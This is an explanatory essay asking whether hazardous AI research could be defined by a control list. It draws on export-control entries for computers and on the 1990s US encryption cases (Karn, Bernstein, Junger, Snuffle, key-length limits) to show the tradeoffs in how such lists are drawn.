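# Can Hazardous AI Research Be Defined by a List of Categories?

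## How control lists apply to knowledge

A control list is an official list of goods, software or knowledge that people need permission to transfer or, in some regimes, to pursue. Governments have long kept such lists for technology with military uses, and some people now want one for artificial intelligence. Their case depends on whether lawmakers can say in advance which AI research, if any, is too dangerous to do or publish freely.

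Research mostly produces intangible technical knowledge, such as know-how, designs, source code and results, which people can share without moving a physical object. Governments have tried to write control lists for this kind of work, including encryption software, tools for breaking into computers and certain biology experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty that would restrict whole categories of AI research.

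The most elaborate lists cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses. The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list, and each state then writes it into its own law. The European Union's version also incorporates several other international agreements. It is 251 pages long and ranges from nuclear reactors to aerospace.

### The parts of an entry

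Entry 4A003.b in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) controls "digital computers" with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 "weighted teraFLOPS". The Commission defines a digital computer as equipment that takes in data, stores it, processes it by changeable instructions and puts out a result, so every phone qualifies. Only the threshold, the number above which control begins, separates a phone from a supercomputer.

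To find a machine's score, an exporter takes each processor's peak rate R of 64-bit additions and multiplications, in trillions per second, multiplies it by a weight W, and adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole arrays of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A machine with a hundred processors that each perform a trillion operations a second therefore scores 90 if they are vector processors, and is controlled under the entry, but scores 30 if they are not, and is not controlled. The threshold was 0.75 in an earlier version of the entry and later 29. It has risen almost a hundredfold in total, while the rest of the wording has hardly changed.

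A threshold also fixes what counts as performance. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero on this measure, however fast it is, and AI chips get much of their speed from working on shorter numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The Commission covers powerful chips of that sort in a separate entry with a different unit, "total processing performance". This is roughly the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the entry controls chips that score 6,000 or more.

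Many entries add a qualifier about purpose. Assemblies that join processors fall under 4A003.c only if they are "specially designed or modified" to raise the combined performance above the limit. The Commission's glossary does not define "specially designed". Notes to some entries also exclude certain items. The entry on radiation-hardened computers, for example, excludes computers specially designed for civil aircraft.

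Export controls cover the software and know-how behind a machine as well as the machine itself. In the entry codes, A stands for equipment, D for software and E for "technology", the Commission's word for know-how. Entry 4D001 controls software specially designed to develop or produce the computers in 4A003, and 4E001 controls the technology for developing, producing or using them. Technology can include blueprints, formulae and algorithms, as well as training, skills and working knowledge. "Development" includes design research, so controls can apply long before anyone builds anything.

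The word "required" keeps this control from covering all of computer engineering. The Commission limits the word to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. That would include a method of linking processors that takes a machine past the limit, but not the design of its casing. Know-how that qualifies stays under control even when an engineer applies it to an uncontrolled product.

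Controls on computer know-how also start at a lower threshold, 24 weighted teraFLOPS, than controls on the computers themselves. So a firm can sell a machine rated at 50 weighted teraFLOPS, which 4A003.b does not cover, yet need permission to explain to the buyer how to design it. A plausible reason is that someone who has learned to design one machine can go on to design a more powerful one.

All these entries define the knowledge they control by reference to an object. The know-how is for a listed computer, which has a measurable property. A new idea about how to train an AI model may not relate to any listed object or have an obvious quantity to measure, so whoever drafts a list of AI research has to describe the idea itself.

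### How knowledge is exported

The US Export Administration Regulations define "export" broadly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, any transmission of an item out of the country is an export, so emailing a controlled design abroad counts as much as shipping the machine. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rules treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled design to a visiting Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil.

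The release can happen without a document, for example through a demonstration, oral briefing or site visit, according to *Key Definitions*, which Boston College wrote for its staff. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the control on the grounds that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt. Applicants for deemed export licences include universities, biochemical firms and the medical and computer sectors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

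Teaching can be an export in the same way, since training counts as a form of technology. But no licence is generally needed to teach registered foreign students in catalogue courses and their laboratories, according to *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* from UMBC, a public university in Maryland.

Not every country goes this far. The British government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, does not count a transfer wholly inside the United Kingdom as an export, whatever the recipient's nationality, so two physicists who would need a licence for a conversation in Boston may not need one for the same conversation in London.

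### Published work and fundamental research

Read alone, these rules would put a good deal of university science under licence. Two exclusions prevent that.

One exclusion covers published work. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the American federal regulations, technology is not controlled once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, whether from a library, at an open conference or on a website. Before publication, an author may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided that the author intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. Some encryption software stays controlled even after publication, as do files ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun, and both are close to being working tools.

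Small facts can determine whether information counts as published. In an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the status of a doctoral thesis on controlled technology could depend on whether the university kept it in open library stacks.

The other exclusion covers fundamental research, including unpublished results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics if they are of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and if the researchers have accepted no limits on doing so for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies even if no journal ever accepts the paper. A sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets,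 but a result can fall under control once a researcher or company decides to withhold it. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, warns its scientists that they also lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship limits on who may join a project.

European rules have similar exemptions, but their scope differs. The European Commission exempts "basic scientific research", defined as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The *Export controls applying to academic research* guidance defines the exemption narrowly, requiring that the work serve solely to add to human knowledge and not address a specific technical problem. It also treats a paper as outside the public domain until it is published, so a British researcher needs a licence to send controlled work to a foreign referee and may commit an offence by emailing it without one. Publication itself generally needs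 no licence, according to the law firm Fieldfisher.

This makes sense for export control, which aims to keep an advantage from particular foreign buyers, because once everyone can read a paper there is no advantage left to keep. But when research is dangerous in anybody's hands, publishing it increases the danger. Under a list with the American exclusions, a developer who posts a hazardous AI method online is exempt, while a developer who keeps it inside the company and shows it to a foreign employee may need a licence. To stop dangerous publication, an AI list would have to drop or narrow the publication exclusion, which is a large part of why most academic science can ignore export control.

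### Three tests for a list

A list is over-inclusive if it covers work that is not hazardous, and under-inclusive if it leaves out work that is. A drafter can try to fix either problem by rewording the entry, but fixing one often makes the other worse.

Some hazardous items are covered by a control list but still allowed, either because an authority licenses them or because no authority with jurisdiction enforces the rule. The list has correctly identified these items, so rewording the entry would change nothing. Officials may even be right to allow them, if the buyer is an ally or the benefit is large. Similarly, someone who points to dangerous AI work that went ahead despite a list may have shown only that enforcement was weak, not that the work is impossible to define.

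Reducing over-inclusion tends to increase under-inclusion, and vice versa. Suppose researchers write 1,000 papers in a year, 10 of which are hazardous, and lawmakers can choose between a broad list and a narrow one.

| | Hazardous papers caught | Harmless papers caught | Hazardous share of all caught | Hazardous papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list | 8 of 10 | 90 of 990 | 8 of 98, about 8% | 2 |
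| Narrow list | 5 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 5 of 15, one third | 5 |

The broad list wrongly catches only 9% of harmless papers, but harmless papers outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so more than nine in ten of the papers it catches are harmless. Any list meant to catch something rare will have this problem.

Which list is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *h* be the harm from one hazardous paper that is not caught, and *c* the harm from catching one harmless paper (delay, legal fees, abandoned work). The total harm is 10*h* with no list, 5*h* + 10*c* with the narrow list, and 2*h* + 90*c* with the broad list. The narrow list is better than no list if *h* is more than twice *c*. Moving from the narrow list to the broad one catches 3 more hazardous papers and 80 more harmless ones, so it is worth doing only if *h* is more than about 27 times *c*. People who think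 a single AI paper could contribute to a catastrophe will find that condition easier to meet than people who expect most hazards to be modest.

The sums are correct only if a paper does no harm once the list has caught it. If officials license four of the eight hazardous papers caught by the broad list, it stops only four, one fewer than a strictly enforced narrow list would, and researchers still have to apply for licenses for 90 harmless papers.

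The example is also simpler than any real case because it stipulates which 10 papers are hazardous. In practice, nobody has a complete record of which papers are hazardous, and the evidence about a real list comes mostly from particular items that it caught or missed.

### Why lawmakers use lists

Fair notice is probably the strongest reason to write a list despite these errors, instead of banning dangerous research in general and letting officials or courts judge each case. Breaking British export controls can mean up to ten years in prison, and someone who faces that penalty should be able to find out beforehand whether the rule covers a project. An engineer can use a data sheet to check whether a project crosses a threshold, but not whether it counts as "research that could endanger the public".

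Real lists give less notice than this suggests. The meaning of "specially designed" is open to dispute, and even numbers can mislead. The European Commission gives a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits as an example of one that meets its threshold of 6,000, but the Commission's own formula gives that chip a score of 4,800. A chip that runs at 320 trillion would therefore meet the threshold according to the example but not according to the formula.

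A list also limits officials, who can use it to stop a shipment only if an entry covers the item. Under the American regulations, an unlisted item falls into a residual class, which the Bureau of Industry and Security labels EAR99. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a set of answers the security company Rapid7 wrote for its customers, notes that exporters can send software in this class to most destinations without a licence. The limit is weaker where the same government writes the list and no court can review it. *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 Congressional Research Service report, records that courts could not review the government's decision to designate an item as a defence article. In such a system, officials exercise their discretion when they draft the list rather than when they license shipments, though the resulting list is public.

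Lists also help states agree, because governments that could never settle on a shared idea of danger can still settle on a numerical threshold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the United States has committed to controlling every item on the Wassenaar lists. The same wording also appears outside the arrangement. China is not a member, but Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department publishes a list with the same entry 4D001 and the same threshold of 24 weighted teraFLOPS.

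The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists have no legal force of their own, as Rapid7 points out, and each state decides whether and how to apply them. The Arrangement's *Control Lists* page warns that they may take effect on different dates in different states. Updates require consensus, so every member has a veto. Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and several European states have responded with national lists of their own. Members still updated the lists in December 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). By then, the European Union's member states had agreed among themselves to control additional items, which the Commission added to the Union's 2025 list.

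## Encryption on the United States Munitions List

Until the end of 1996, the United States regulated most encryption software as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department put this software on the United States Munitions List, its control list for military goods, alongside tanks, radar and body armour. Exporters of anything on the list needed a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

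Category XIII(b)(1) of the list covered cryptographic equipment, components and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems". Unlike the European entry for computers, it set no threshold, so it covered weak ciphers as well as strong ones. Schneier (1996) reprints the entry and its nine exceptions in *Applied Cryptography*, a handbook for programmers. Most of the exceptions exempted products with a particular civilian use, such as cash machines, pay-television receivers, copy-protected software, virus protection and certain smart cards. Exception (vi) exempted products "limited to data authentication", which check that nobody has altered a message or that a user is genuine, provided the product "does not allow for encryption" beyond what the check needs.

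### Why officials defined encryption by its function

Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign messages. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a sworn statement by William Lowell, who headed the State Department's licensing office. Lowell said that encryption had hidden military messages throughout history and could also hide those of terrorists and drug smugglers. There are endless ways to scramble a message, so a list of named ciphers would have gone out of date as soon as a programmer altered one. A definition by function covered every cipher, including those not yet invented. It was also easy to apply in most cases, because an official could run a program and see whether it turned readable text into text that could be read only with a key.

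A test of function also seemed to separate tools from ideas. ITAR distinguished "defense articles", such as rifles, from "technical data", which is mostly know-how for making or using them. The exclusion for published information applied only to technical data. In a letter to Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export encryption code, the U.S. Department of State (1995) said it controlled such code "because it can function to encrypt communications", not because of any information in it. On this view, a scientist could freely publish the theory of a cipher, but a program that carried out the cipher remained controlled even after publication.

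ITAR defined software to include "algorithms" and "logic flow," which made that line hard to draw. An algorithm is a method, which a mathematician can describe in equations or plain English without using a computer.

### The case for control

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had worried about public research on encryption since the 1970s. In 1979 its director, Bobby Inman, warned in a speech that unrestrained public discussion of the subject could seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence (Banisar, 1999, *Stopping Science*). Even opponents of the controls generally did not deny that this intelligence was valuable, and Karn, who sued over his code, did not dispute it in court.

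Controls could protect that intelligence without stopping every copy of every program. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and many will use none if they have to find and install it themselves. Keeping encryption out of exported products could therefore leave a lot of foreign traffic readable, even if a determined programmer abroad could get strong code. Banisar, a critic of the NSA, thinks the agency's efforts delayed the widespread use of encryption by more than twenty years. Those efforts also included pressuring research funders, imposing secrecy orders on patents and lobbying other governments, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the Munitions List.

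Crime is a weaker argument for export controls. *Cryptobabble* (Rua, 1998) describes a California case in which the police never caught the accomplices of a man who traded child pornography, partly because he communicated only in encrypted messages. But Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, so an export rule would not have helped.

The delay also left banks, businesses and ordinary people abroad with weaker protection. Category XIII(b)(1) fairly accurately identified software that keeps secrets. But whether a secret is dangerous depends on who is keeping it, and the entry did not take that into account, apart from its exceptions for certain products.

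### The same code on paper and on disk

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the first edition of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which prints source code for several ciphers. Source code is the program text a programmer writes, which a computer must translate, or "compile", before running it. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control (*Response to CJ request for Applied Cryptography*, 1994).

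Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department ruled that the diskette was a defence article. According to EFF, the digital rights group that helped Karn with the case, officials first pointed out that each program on the disk was in its own file and so was easy to compile. In its 1995 letter, the department relied on the broader argument that the disk held working software, while a book held information.

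Karn's lawyers disputed this in *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Bass, Trissell and Cooper, 1995), arguing that neither the book nor the disk could encrypt anything until a programmer had done further work. They estimated that an ordinary programmer could produce a working program in under five hours from the book and under two hours from the disk. Most of the difference was typing and proofreading.

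Judge Richey (1996) sided with the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, finding it rational to treat the disk more strictly than the book because using the disk took less time and effort. But one person can type out the code from the book and give copies to everyone else, so restricting only the disk delayed the code's spread by an afternoon. The judge's reason would be good if every foreign user had to type out the code.

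Supporters of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, used the gap. Federal prosecutors had investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, after the program spread over the internet. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a scanner could read easily. PGP's makers printed the code of a later version in 1997. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released a working program without anyone having exported software.

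Officials chose to leave printed code uncontrolled, which was under-inclusion in the terms of the three tests. Government lawyers in Karn's case conceded that the ease of copying code from a page "may compel reconsideration of the status of printed source codes". But controlling printed code would have meant licensing books, which American courts protect more strongly than almost anything else.

The definition was also too broad. In 1997, the U.S. Department of Commerce (1997), which had by then taken over responsibility, told Karn that it intended to refuse a licence for his disk. It listed the disk's contents as including the Vigenère cipher, which dates from the sixteenth century, and Enigma, the German cipher that Allied codebreakers read during the Second World War. The disk also held much stronger ciphers, so the refusal does not show that officials would have stopped the old ones on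 their own, but Category XIII(b)(1) had covered them all equally.

### Where an idea becomes a tool

Information and software were even harder to tell apart in new research. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and in June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Robinson (1992), writing for the department, replied that Snuffle was a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm" and therefore a defence article. He added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might fall outside the department's control, so a finished product that could encrypt messages might face lighter rules than the method it used.

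Bernstein could not find out whether this ruling covered his academic paper as well as his programs. In 1993 he submitted five items separately: the paper, an encryption program, a decryption program, an English description of how to use Snuffle, and English instructions for programming a computer to run it. Bernstein explains in *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein* that he mainly wanted to see whether the government would call a mathematical description a defence article. The U.S. Department of State (1993) classified all five items as defence articles on the ground that they contained "cryptographic source code".

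The department changed its position after Bernstein sued in 1995. Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, records that the programs remained defence articles, the two English texts became technical data, and the paper was not controlled. In 1996 officials added that Bernstein could publish or teach from the English texts, but would need a licence if he exported them to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

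The State Department had a reason for each of these distinctions, since a program is closer to a working tool than a page of equations is. But the Ninth Circuit later noted that the English instructions were almost a word-for-word translation of the source code. The department had therefore applied two sets of rules to the same method, depending on the language Bernstein wrote it in.

Officials took three years to decide that the Munitions List did not cover Bernstein's mathematics paper. In the meantime, Bernstein turned down Schneier's offer to include Snuffle in his book, and held back other papers and programs. As a party to the lawsuit, Bernstein had reason to stress the damage, but other researchers also gave the court sworn statements about work that they had censored or that had got them into trouble.

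The exclusion for published work did not help Bernstein. In a 1993 telephone call, an official named Charles Ray told him that a person who knowingly put controlled information in a public library might face penalties if a foreigner obtained it. Bernstein concluded that the exclusion was circular, because he could legally publish only what someone had already published. A year later, the same office released Schneier's book because it was in the public domain.

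In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, but the change hardly loosened the rules for researchers. Commerce denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published work and fundamental research, and it treated posting a program on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed code remained exempt, although the department reserved the right to restrict code that was easy to scan.

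Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who taught a course on computers and the law, tested the new rules in 1997. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that he needed a licence to export most of the programs he had submitted. He would also need one to export the chapter in electronic form if it included controlled code.

| Item | Form | Official ruling |
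|---|---|---|
| *Applied Cryptography* | Printed book with source code | Free to export (1994) |
| The same source code | Diskette | Defence article (1994) |
| Snuffle programs | Source code | Defence articles (1992, 1993) |
| Snuffle instructions | English | Defence articles (1993), then technical data (1995) |
| Snuffle paper | English and equations | Defence article (1993), then uncontrolled (1995) |
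| Junger's textbook chapter | Print | Free to export (1997) |
| Most of Junger's programs | Software | Licence needed (1997) |

### How Snuffle built a cipher from a hash function

Bernstein developed Snuffle because he had heard that the government controlled encryption but let people export one-way hash functions, a distinction that struck him as "silly". A hash function turns an input into a short output of fixed length. It is "one-way" if nobody can work back from the output to the input. Computers that check passwords, for example, store the hash of each password, so a thief who steals the file still has to guess the passwords.

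Bernstein found a way to encrypt messages with a one-way hash function, even though such a function can't practically be run backwards to unscramble them. The sender and recipient both run the function forwards to generate the same secret numbers, which the sender adds to the message and the recipient subtracts.

Back (1997) posted the source code in *snuffle.c* from a British university address, so the code was evidently already abroad. The program treats each character as a number from 0 to 255, and when a sum passes 255 it starts again from 0.

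1. The sender and recipient agree on a secret key of up to 64 characters.
2. Before every 32 characters of the message, the program mixes the key with a record of the 64 most recent steps and feeds the result to the hash function. The output is 32 new numbers, which act as a mask.
3. The program adds each character of the message, *p*, to two earlier values of *x*, then adds the next mask number, *m*, and then adds the previous character of scrambled text, *c*:

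xₙ = pₙ + xₙ₋₂₄ + xₙ₋₅₅

hₙ = xₙ + mₙ

cₙ = cₙ₋₁ + hₙ

4. The recipient, who has the same key and can generate the same mask, subtracts everything in reverse order.

Suppose the character is H, which computers store as 72, and the two earlier values of *x* are 30 and 50. Adding all three gives 152. Adding a mask number of 200 gives 352, which wraps around to 96 because counting restarts at 0 after 255. If the previous scrambled character was 10, the program adds it and sends 106. The recipient subtracts 10 to get 96, subtracts 200 to get 152 (wrapping from 0 back to 255), and subtracts 30 and 50 to get 72.

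The record in step 2 consists of the values of *h*, which anyone who intercepts the message can work out by subtracting each scrambled character from the next. But an eavesdropper without the key does not know what went into the hash function and so cannot generate the mask. All the secrecy comes from the hash function, since Snuffle itself only adds and subtracts. Bernstein (1992) told the State Department in *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software* that only 15 lines of each program did the encrypting or decrypting.

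The Snuffle source code that Bernstein submitted did not include a hash function. It was meant to work with Snefru, a hash function that Xerox gave away for free. In *Commodity Jurisdiction appeal for snuffle 5.0 software*, Bernstein (1993) therefore argued that Snuffle did not meet the definition in Category XIII(b)(1), because it could not keep anything secret on its own.

### Whether hash functions were free to export

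One-way hash functions seem to have been exportable in practice. Bernstein stated under oath that Xerox exported the hash function Snefru without a licence, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that ITAR did not control one-way hash functions. *Snuffle Destroys United States* (Junger, 1997) also describes them as exportable.

The text was less clear about hash functions. Bernstein relied on exception (vi), for authentication, but that exception required that the product not allow encryption, and Snuffle showed that a hash function does allow it. A better argument is that a hash function never fell under the main definition, because by itself it keeps no message secret. Exporters at the time were unsure too. *I need exportable crypto revisited* (1995), a message to a mailing list, reads the text as exempting hash functions for authentication but reports that someone who had dealt with the process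 had said otherwise.

The government could defend treating Snuffle differently from a hash function, because the heading of Category XIII(b) referred to components "specifically designed or modified" for encryption. That describes Snuffle, whose only purpose is encryption, but not a hash function, which has many uses. However, this defense makes the test depend on what the software's author intended it for instead of what it can do, and anyone abroad could still combine an uncontrolled hash function with 15 lines of arithmetic.

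Snuffle was one of several systems that encrypted with hash functions. Bernstein's declaration names three other published ones, and contributors to *Hashes into Ciphers*, a mailing-list discussion, recall that Karn described another in 1991. Bernstein later developed the idea into Salsa20, a fast and well-regarded cipher that he also calls Snuffle 2005.

### Secrecy without encryption

Back guessed in 1997 that someone could also find a way to get encryption out of authentication systems. In 1998, Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, published a way to keep messages secret using authentication instead of encryption. He called it "chaffing and winnowing", after the separation of grain from husks.

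The sender and recipient share a secret key, but use it only for ordinary authentication. The sender splits the message into numbered packets, leaves them in plain text, and attaches to each a tag, called a message authentication code, calculated from the packet and the key. The recipient repeats the calculation and throws away any packet whose tag is wrong.

The secrecy comes from adding fake packets, or chaff, with random tags. In the simplest version each packet carries one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the chaff supplies the opposite bit. To send the message "10", the sender and whoever adds the chaff transmit four packets between them:

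| Packet number | Bit | Tag | Does the tag match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5821 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 3094 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 7716 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1480 | No |

The recipient keeps the packets with matching tags and reads "10". An eavesdropper cannot check the tags and sees both bits at every position, so a message of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible readings. This works only if the genuine tags look random to anyone without the key. Authentication does not strictly require that, but common methods are thought to satisfy it.

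Adding chaff takes no key, so a stranger can do it. The sender might use only authentication software, which exception (vi) had released from control and the Commerce Department's list still exempted, while an internet provider mixed in the chaff. Officials could have replied that the whole arrangement fits Category XIII(b)(1) because it has the capability of maintaining secrecy. But they would then have had to decide whether to control the authentication software, which online commerce depends on, or the software that produces random packets.

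The simple version of chaffing is also very wasteful. With 32-bit packet numbers and 64-bit tags, it sends 194 bits for every bit of the message. Rivest described more efficient versions, but foreigners who wanted secrecy had easier ways to get it, so chaffing probably did the NSA very little harm.

Defining a category by function, such as encryption, causes a problem when a combination of parts can perform the function but none of the parts can alone. If a list covers only the finished combination, people can export the parts and assemble them abroad, but if it covers the parts, it also restricts the tools that protect passwords and bank transfers.

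### The First Amendment challenge

Karn, Bernstein and Junger all argued that the controls violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Richey rejected the argument in Karn's case. He assumed that source code could count as speech, but found that the government was restricting it because of what the code did, not because of any idea it expressed. That allowed him to apply a lenient test, and he declined to second-guess the President's judgement that exports would harm national security.

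Marilyn Patel, the trial judge in Bernstein's case, ruled the other way on the ITAR licensing rules in 1996. In 1997 she also struck down the Commerce rules, partly because they treated encryption software worse than other software. The government appealed, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein.

Judge Betty Fletcher, who wrote the majority opinion, treated the licensing system as a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code can also control a computer. Fletcher did not think this removed the code's protection as speech. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

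The majority then examined the licensing process. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard the judges considered little better than no limit. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of direct and immediate harm that can justify a prior restraint.

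The majority objected mainly to the procedure. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow, did not treat all software as expressive, and did not address compiled programs. On this reasoning, a list with clear criteria, firm deadlines and prompt access to the courts might have survived, even if it covered some of the same research.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use source code to communicate, but thought that most people who receive encryption code want to run it, and that exporting it is therefore more like conduct than speech. He quoted Gwin (1998), who had ruled against Junger on similar grounds in *Junger v. Daley*. Nelson also noted that the rules covered encryption hardware but not printed articles, which suggested that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his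 own work, but not have them struck down for everyone.

Nelson was probably right about most exports and Fletcher about most research. But a definition based on function covers both a company shipping a product and a student circulating a new method.

The Ninth Circuit's decision never became binding precedent, though people still often cite it as having established that code is protected speech. In September 1999 Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion and ordered a larger panel to rehear the case. According to the Clearinghouse's online case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000. She ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. Karn (2000) made the mistake early,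 in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, counting two appeals courts in favour of protecting source code nine months after the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion.

The other appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled on Junger's case in April 2000, and its opinion does stand as precedent. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it reversed Gwin's decision. But it also held that courts should consider what code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security could be one such reason. It did not decide whether the encryption controls were constitutional. The Commerce Department had rewritten the rules that January, so the court sent the case back for Gwin to consider the new ones.

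## Key-length limits on exported encryption

From 1992, American officials let companies export some encryption products with short keys fairly easily, but generally required a licence for products with longer keys. The Commerce Department largely gave up this distinction when it rewrote its rules in January 2000. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) compare sorting encryption by key length to sorting guns by calibre. Calibre separates civilian guns from military ones fairly well, because people hunt and shoot targets with small arms, but only armies need artillery.

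Strength does not separate civilian from military encryption, because a bank moving a billion dollars needs a cipher as strong as one that protects a top-secret message. But a limit on strength could separate messages the NSA could read from those it could not, which was closer to what officials wanted.

### From 40 bits to 56

An eavesdropper with no better method can try every possible key until one turns the message into readable text. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Key length is therefore a good measure of a cipher's strength, but only if the cipher has no flaw that allows a faster attack.

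That condition probably explains why the 1992 deal specified ciphers as well as a maximum key length. The NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on faster export approval for products that used approved ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. Officials approved two ciphers, both RSA trade secrets.

Diffie and Landau doubt that the 40-bit limit pleased anyone. In 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in a month or so, and companies need to keep product plans and personnel records secret for much longer. But even weak encryption could hurt the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to test whether a message is worth recording, and it must decrypt the message first.

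The limit excluded the American government's standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. The State Department allowed some exports of DES to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let manufacturers export 56-bit products to other customers for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a spare key. The administration dropped that condition in September 1998.

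Three months later the administration persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt a 64-bit limit for mass-market products. This tightened the international rules, because the Wassenaar list had not previously restricted mass-market encryption software.

### How fast the limit aged

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values (about 1.1 trillion), and a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ (about 72,000 trillion). A 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work to guess.

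Suppose that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. An attacker who can just manage 40 bits today needs 16 doublings to manage 56 bits in the same time and for the same money:

16 × 1.5 years = 24 years

People publicly broke a 40-bit key and a 56-bit key within two years of each other, although by this estimate a 56-bit key should not have been as easy to break until 2019 as a 40-bit key was in 1995.

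| Date | Key | Equipment | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| First half of 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers' computers | Several months |
| Early 1998 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

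The key broken in 1995 protected a session recorded from the export version of the Netscape web browser. A researcher in France found it using idle machines at three institutions, two hours after another group had. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) announced the next break in the table, made in a contest set by RSA. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, also used idle machines. An RSA employee called the exportable software "so weak as to be useless", according to The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US*. RSA had helped negotiate the 40-bit limit five years earlier, but by 1997 it had good reason to want a higher one.

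A participant in key-search contests recalls in *On 40-bit encryption* that the first search for a 56-bit DES key took several months. The Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

The 24-year figure is wrong for these attackers because they did not keep their budgets fixed. Goldberg's workstations tested 100 billion keys an hour and would have taken 82 years to search every 56-bit key. EFF's machine tested 88 billion keys a second, about 3,200 times as many. The comparison is rough because the two attacks were on different ciphers. Ordinary progress in computing would have taken 17 years to produce that increase, but EFF achieved it within 18 months by paying for chips designed only to test keys. At 88 billion keys a second, searching every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds.

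A key-length threshold based on an attacker's budget has to allow for faster chips and for attackers who spend more, recruit volunteers or design special hardware. Lawmakers who set a threshold for training compute or parameter count in a list of AI technologies face a similar problem when developers achieve the same capability with less compute or fewer parameters.

Officials raised the limit faster than computers improved. Four more bits would have kept pace with a doubling of computing power every 18 months between 1992 and 1998, and officials added 16. But Diffie and Landau call the 56-bit limit "too little, too late". EFF had broken DES two months before the administration freed it for export, and by then customers around the world expected 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user, so customers had little reason to buy anything weaker.

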